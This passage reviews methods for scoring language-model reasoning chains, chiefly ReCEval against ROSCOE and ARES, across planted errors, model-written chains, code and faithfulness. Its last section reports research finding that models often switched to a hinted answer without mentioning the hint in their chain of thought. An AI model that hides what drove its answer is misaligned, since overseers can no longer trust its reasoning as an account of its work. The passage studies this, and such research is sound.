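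Information gain can also work without training on human-written chains. With GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, D on the three kinds of padding (the two kinds of repetition and the irrelevant steps) was between 0.65 and 0.67 after this training and between 0.58 and 0.60 without it. The larger LLaMA-7B reached 0.68 to 0.70 without it, so a better model can make up for the lack of this training.

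Prasad and colleagues also checked whether chains gain information at every step. This was true of 72.7% of the human-written chains and 35% to 39% of the padded ones, depending on the kind of padding. The difference is large, but requiring a gain above zero at every step would be a bad test, because it would reject more than a quarter of the good chains and accept more than a third of the padded ones. One likely reason good chains fail is that some useful steps only prepare for later ones. When the researchers measured the gain over any three consecutive steps instead, 92.0% of the human-written chains passed, but so did 81% to 83% of the padded ones.

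### What planted errors cannot show

With planted errors, the researchers know exactly what is wrong and where, so they don't have to rely on annotators who may disagree. But a planted error doesn't affect the rest of the chain as a real one would. In the Moon example, the chain concludes that the Moon doesn't orbit Earth, then explains in the next sentence what makes it orbit. A model that made this mistake on its own might well reason from it to a different answer, leaving no contradiction for an NLI model to find.

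Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that the difference between planted and natural errors can matter a great deal. They trained small models to recognise planted errors in multiplication and sudoku. On multiplication, a version of Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of errors that a model had made naturally. The individual planted errors weren't unrealistic, since the program that produced them could reproduce 99 of 100 natural errors exactly. This experiment is about models correcting themselves, and nobody trained ReCEval's scores on planted errors, so the drop may not carry over.

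The Somers' D of ROSCOE's fine-tuned alignment scores was between 0.76 and 1.00 on six datasets with planted errors, but between 0.34 and 0.58 on five sets of model-written chains that experts had checked. Fine-tuning on planted errors raised the result on one of the planted datasets from 0.52 to 0.88 but did not improve it on any of the model-written sets.

The mix of errors is also artificial, because Prasad and colleagues planted one error per chain and tested each kind separately. The results therefore don't show how well the scores would do on the errors that models commonly make. Golovneva and colleagues had experts check 965 model-written chains, and only 10 contained a repetition, which makes ROSCOE's advantage on that error less important. The most common problem was a missing step, which occurred in 396 chains.

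Prasad and colleagues left missing steps out of their test because such errors are hard to evaluate without a reference. Much newer models still have difficulty with them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on reasoning chains with planted errors, and all six had the most trouble detecting omissions. The missing link in step 2 of the Moon chain is an omission.

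## ReCEval on errors that models made, and later tests

Prasad and colleagues also tested ReCEval on chains that language models had written, using human labels collected for ROSCOE. One set solves problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The other answers questions from DROP, which require a model to read a paragraph and then count, compare or calculate. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, wrote the DROP chains. Annotators marked the errors in each chain and rated its overall quality and coherence.

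The table gives Somers' D for whichever ReCEval score and whichever group of ROSCOE scores did best on each row.

| What people judged | ReCEval, GSM8K | ROSCOE, GSM8K | ReCEval, DROP | ROSCOE, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Factual error | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Hallucination | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
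| Faulty logic | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Commonsense error | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Redundant step | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Repetition | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic error | 0.32 | 0.44 | – | – |

ReCEval is ahead on most rows, but usually by very little. When people rated two GSM8K chains differently for overall quality, ReCEval ranked the better one higher 68% of the time, ignoring ties (a D of 0.36), compared with 64% for ROSCOE. On DROP, the figures are 61% and 60%.

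ReCEval does worse on arithmetic, although neither figure in that row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Prasad and colleagues say that their scores weren't designed for arithmetic and that a calculator could handle it better. DROP is also a weak test of a method for judging steps, because fewer than 20% of its chains have more than one step.

### Why the scores drop

On planted hallucinations, ReCEval's best score had a D of 0.89, meaning it ranked about 94% of pairs correctly. On GSM8K hallucinations, the best D was 0.28, or 64% of pairs. The PVI score had a large lead over the entailment score on planted hallucinations, but the two were nearly equal on GSM8K (0.28 against 0.27).

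One reason is that a GSM8K chain can contain several errors. A chain without a hallucination may still have faulty logic or a wrong sum, whereas in the planted test it was a sound human-written chain. A good scorer should give such a faulty chain a lower score, but this lowers the D for hallucinations.

Real errors are also harder to locate. In one GSM8K problem, John has three boxes measuring 5 by 6 by 4 inches, with walls 1 inch thick, and the question asks for their total inner volume. The model multiplied 5 × 6 × 4 to get 120, multiplied by 3 to get 360, and then added a pointless step, 360 × 1 = 360. All three calculations are correct, but the chain ignores the walls, which reduce the inside of each box to 3 by 4 by 2 inches and the total to 72 cubic inches. No single conclusion stands out as false the way the planted "so the Moon does not orbit Earth" does.

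Prasad and colleagues use this chain as an example of repetition. Its information gain score was 0.12, compared with 0.68 for a correct chain about potted plants, while ROSCOE's repetition score ranked it above the correct one. ReCEval scored the chain low because its last step adds nothing, not because the walls are missing.

Disagreement among annotators, which doesn't affect planted errors, may also contribute to the drop. The paper doesn't separate these causes, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from ReCEval and how much from the harder measurement.

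### Choosing among sampled chains

A weak score might still help a model choose among its own answers. Prasad and colleagues had FLAN-T5-XXL, a 2022 model, write 20 reasoning chains for each GSM8K problem. If one chain had the highest value on every ReCEval score, they kept it. Otherwise they ranked the chains on each score, added up the ranks and kept the chain with the lowest total.

Accuracy was 17.3% when the model wrote a single chain using its most probable word each time, and it rose to 20.5% with ReCEval's correctness scores and information gain combined. The correctness scores alone gave 19.6%, and information gain alone gave 18.7%. The best result with ROSCOE was 19.0%.

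Prasad and colleagues don't compare ReCEval with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the 20 chains. It was an obvious comparison to include, because majority voting needs no scorer and was already well known in 2023. They suggest combining ReCEval with such methods in future work, but without voting's accuracy on the same chains, the experiment gives no reason to prefer ReCEval to voting. Current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

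### Replacing the NLI model

ReCEval's NLI model is small and old, and a newer language model might work better. Prasad and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 EntailmentBank chains with planted errors, asking GPT-3.5 to rate from 0 to 1 how well the premises entailed the conclusion. Replacing the NLI model with GPT-3.5 changed D from 0.89 to 0.86 for hallucinations, from 0.88 to 0.91 for negated claims and from 0.39 to 0.38 for swapped claims. For information gain, D was 0.02 to 0.04 higher with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-2 XL. These differences are too small to mean much with 50 chains.

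*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with newer models. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for two of ReCEval's correctness checks: entailment within a step and contradiction with earlier claims. One of the datasets was DeltaBench, a collection of long model-written chains with labelled errors.

The paper that introduced ARES compared it with ReCEval's entailment and contradiction checks on DeltaBench. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. ReCEval's entailment check got 0.416, its contradiction check got 0.483, and ARES got 0.708.

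The 0.416 overstates how well the entailment check worked. Its average recall was exactly 0.500 in every round of testing, which is what a checker gets by giving every step the same verdict, so it was not separating good steps from bad ones at all.

Part of the problem is that the entailment check uses only the premises within the step, and the contradiction check compares the conclusion with one earlier claim at a time. You et al. also simply asked GPT-4o-mini whether all the preceding claims together entailed the new one. This scored 0.699, almost as high as ARES, so most of the improvement on these chains came from supplying the full context.

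These results come from a rival team, You et al., who tested only part of ReCEval and left out its PVI score and information gain. They also judged individual steps, whereas ReCEval was built to score whole chains. The ranking also depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ReCEval's entailment check scored 0.528 on DeltaBench and ARES scored 0.498.

According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeltaBench labels whole sections instead of sentences and omits errors that the model may have corrected later in the chain. A checker that correctly flags one of these errors can therefore get a lower score.

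### Errors that spread

ARES is designed for propagated errors, where a step follows from earlier claims that are wrong. Weiqiu You and colleagues built an artificial dataset, ClaimTrees, to isolate these errors. Each problem gives a starting symbol and rules for getting from one symbol to another. The researchers remove one rule, which makes every step from that point on unsound.

In one example, the chain correctly derives H3 and then AZ. Its next two steps are:

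- Step 7 uses the rule AZ → SG to derive SG.
- Step 8 uses the rule SG → C6 to derive C6.

The problem contains no rule AZ → SG, so step 7 is wrong. The rule in step 8 exists, but the chain never validly derived SG, so step 8 is unsound too. ReCEval's entailment check accepted both steps, since each makes sense on its own. Its contradiction check rejected both, but it also rejected the correct step that derived H3. When given all the earlier claims, GPT-4o-mini caught step 7 but accepted step 8, because the false claim about SG was now among its premises.

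ARES avoids this by building up a set of accepted claims. It starts with the facts in the question and estimates the probability that they entail the first step. It then adds that step to the set with the same probability, so a step with a probability of 0.8 gets in on about 80% of runs. The next step is judged against whatever is in the set. After N runs, the score for step k is an average:

score of step k = (1/N) × Σ P_entail(claims accepted in run i, step k)

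In the example, SG almost never gets into the set, so nothing supports C6. The drawback is the number of runs. For a ten-step chain, You and colleagues need 265 runs to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true average. Many of these runs repeat the same question to the model, so the actual number of calls is much lower.

ClaimTrees also shows a limit of comparing claims in pairs. Deriving C6 takes both "I have SG" and "SG leads to C6". A contradiction can also depend on two claims together. In the earlier ferry example, "the van can board" contradicts the 2.0-metre limit and the van's height of 2.2 metres combined, but not either one alone. ReCEval's consistency score never combines the two.

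Prasad and colleagues had tried joining all the earlier claims into one text, but this made little difference to their results on planted errors. That may be because most of those errors conflicted with a single claim, as a negated fact does.

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.903 on ClaimTrees as a whole, while ReCEval's two checks scored 0.336 and 0.513. But You and colleagues designed the dataset to show where ARES does best. They acknowledge that propagation is limited in the naturally occurring chains they used, and that annotators don't always label it.

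### Code, human ratings and trained checkers

The full version of ReCEval, which includes information gain, has done badly on reasoning about computer code. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 732 chains that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had written while generating code, summarising it or looking for bugs. Experts labelled each chain's reasoning as correct or incorrect. ReCEval's D was 0.13 and 0.09 on the two code-generation sets, −0.02 on summaries and −0.09 on bug detection. None of these results is clearly different from chance.

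Li and colleagues then examined cases where ReCEval and two other methods had disagreed with the experts. GPT-5.2 diagnosed the problems, and people confirmed 61 of the 65 diagnoses they checked. Two of the problems match weaknesses in ReCEval's design. First, ReCEval scores a chain by its worst step, so one misjudged step could give a good chain a low score. Second, its tools for splitting sentences and judging entailment mishandled statements that mixed English with code, and 91% of the mistakes in this second group were false alarms. Li and colleagues also averaged ReCEval's scores into one number, whereas Prasad and colleagues report them separately, and this may have hurt its results.

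GPT-4o-mini, asked to rate the chains directly, was no better, with a D between −0.01 and 0.09. Li and colleagues' own method uses the same model but lets it search the web and lowers the score of chains that are overconfident about an ambiguous task. Its D was between 0.28 and 0.44. When the method didn't check claims against outside evidence, its D on problems from real software projects fell from 0.28 to −0.04. Even a very capable reader often can't tell from the chain alone whether a function behaves as described.

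ReCEval's agreement with human ratings of more ordinary reasoning varied by dataset. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, three experts rated 150 chains from each of four datasets. ReCEval's D was 0.26 on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, where it beat the paper's own method (0.23). It was 0.05 on GSM8K and about −0.02 on both EntailmentBank and a set of formal logic problems. The researchers had chosen these chains as high-quality examples, so the chains may have differed little in quality. The low GSM8K figure therefore doesn't contradict Prasad and colleagues' 0.36, which came from chains with many real errors.

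The same paper planted up to six errors at a time in chains that five newer models had written about political claims. ReCEval's D was below 0.05 for every model. Its advantage on errors planted in EntailmentBank's tidy science explanations did not carry over to these chains.

Trained step-checkers, the process reward models introduced earlier, are now the main alternative to general language models as judges. On PRMBench, where many of the errors are deliberate modifications, You and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.749 from a checker trained on mathematics, but only 0.596 when they used it to run ReCEval's contradiction check. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, the checker alone scored 0.594 and the ReCEval version scored 0.624, so the checker's performance didn't carry over well to abstract rules.

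Training such a checker may not require human labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained one from a language model's judgments and compared it with that model used directly as a judge. The trained checker did better on all four datasets in ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first wrong step in a chain or reporting that there is none.

Most of the judges in these comparisons were small, cheap models. Their poor results show that asking a language model for a rating isn't always better than using ReCEval, but they are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 can judge reasoning.

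### Which reasoning is easiest to learn from

Two of ReCEval's authors, Archiki Prasad and Mohit Bansal, have since studied what makes a whole style of reasoning useful. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models on GSM8K solutions in 14 styles, including bare answers, short explanations, long explanations with checking, and computer programs.

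They wanted to know how much of a model has to change before it learns a style. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers, and widening them gives the model more trainable parameters. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with 30 sizes of addition for each style. A style's intrinsic dimensionality is the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. They based this threshold on the best style's accuracy after one pass through the data.

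Styles that needed fewer trainable parameters generalized better to new problems. Programs executed by a computer needed about 1.5 million and had the best average accuracy over six test sets, 46.2%. Short explanations needed 3.9 million and averaged 32.6%, and bare answers needed 5.2 billion and averaged 7.2%. Across the 14 styles, the rank correlation between needing fewer parameters and accuracy was 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 1-billion one. Chain length predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24.

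Correctness still mattered. When half of the short explanations led to wrong answers, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion, and accuracy fell to 20.6%. On a group of tasks such as counting rectangles and continuing number sequences, answers without reasoning were both the easiest style to learn and the most accurate.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues describe scores such as ReCEval and ROSCOE as mainly "proxies for instance-level correctness", which don't explain why a model learns well from one style and badly from another. That description is fair, since every test of ReCEval above concerns errors in individual chains. But the new measure can't replace ReCEval, because it doesn't score individual chains and needs dozens of training runs per style.

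### What a step-checker can't see

Prasad and colleagues state two limits of ReCEval in the original paper. The first concerns implicit knowledge, because ReCEval assumes that the question and the earlier steps contain everything needed to judge a step. If a chain concludes that a metal spoon will get hot in soup without mentioning that metal conducts heat, the score depends on whether the underlying models have learned that fact. The results on code show that this can matter a lot when the missing knowledge is specialised.

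The second limit is that a chain may not be faithful to the model's internal reasoning. Prasad and colleagues note this problem and leave it to future work.

Asking a language model to rate faithfulness doesn't solve this problem. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated chains on four qualities, including faithfulness, defined as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. Its ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. GPT-4o-mini had only the text, so it was probably rating how good the argument looked.

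Researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, so current models may have different rates.

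The researchers could detect the hint's influence because they had the model's answers both with and without it. A step-checker gets only one chain, which could read the same whether the model got its answer from that reasoning or from the hint. If the hinted answer is wrong, the checker may find a faulty step, but that wouldn't show whether the mistake led the model to the answer or the model chose the answer first and then wrote a bad argument for it.
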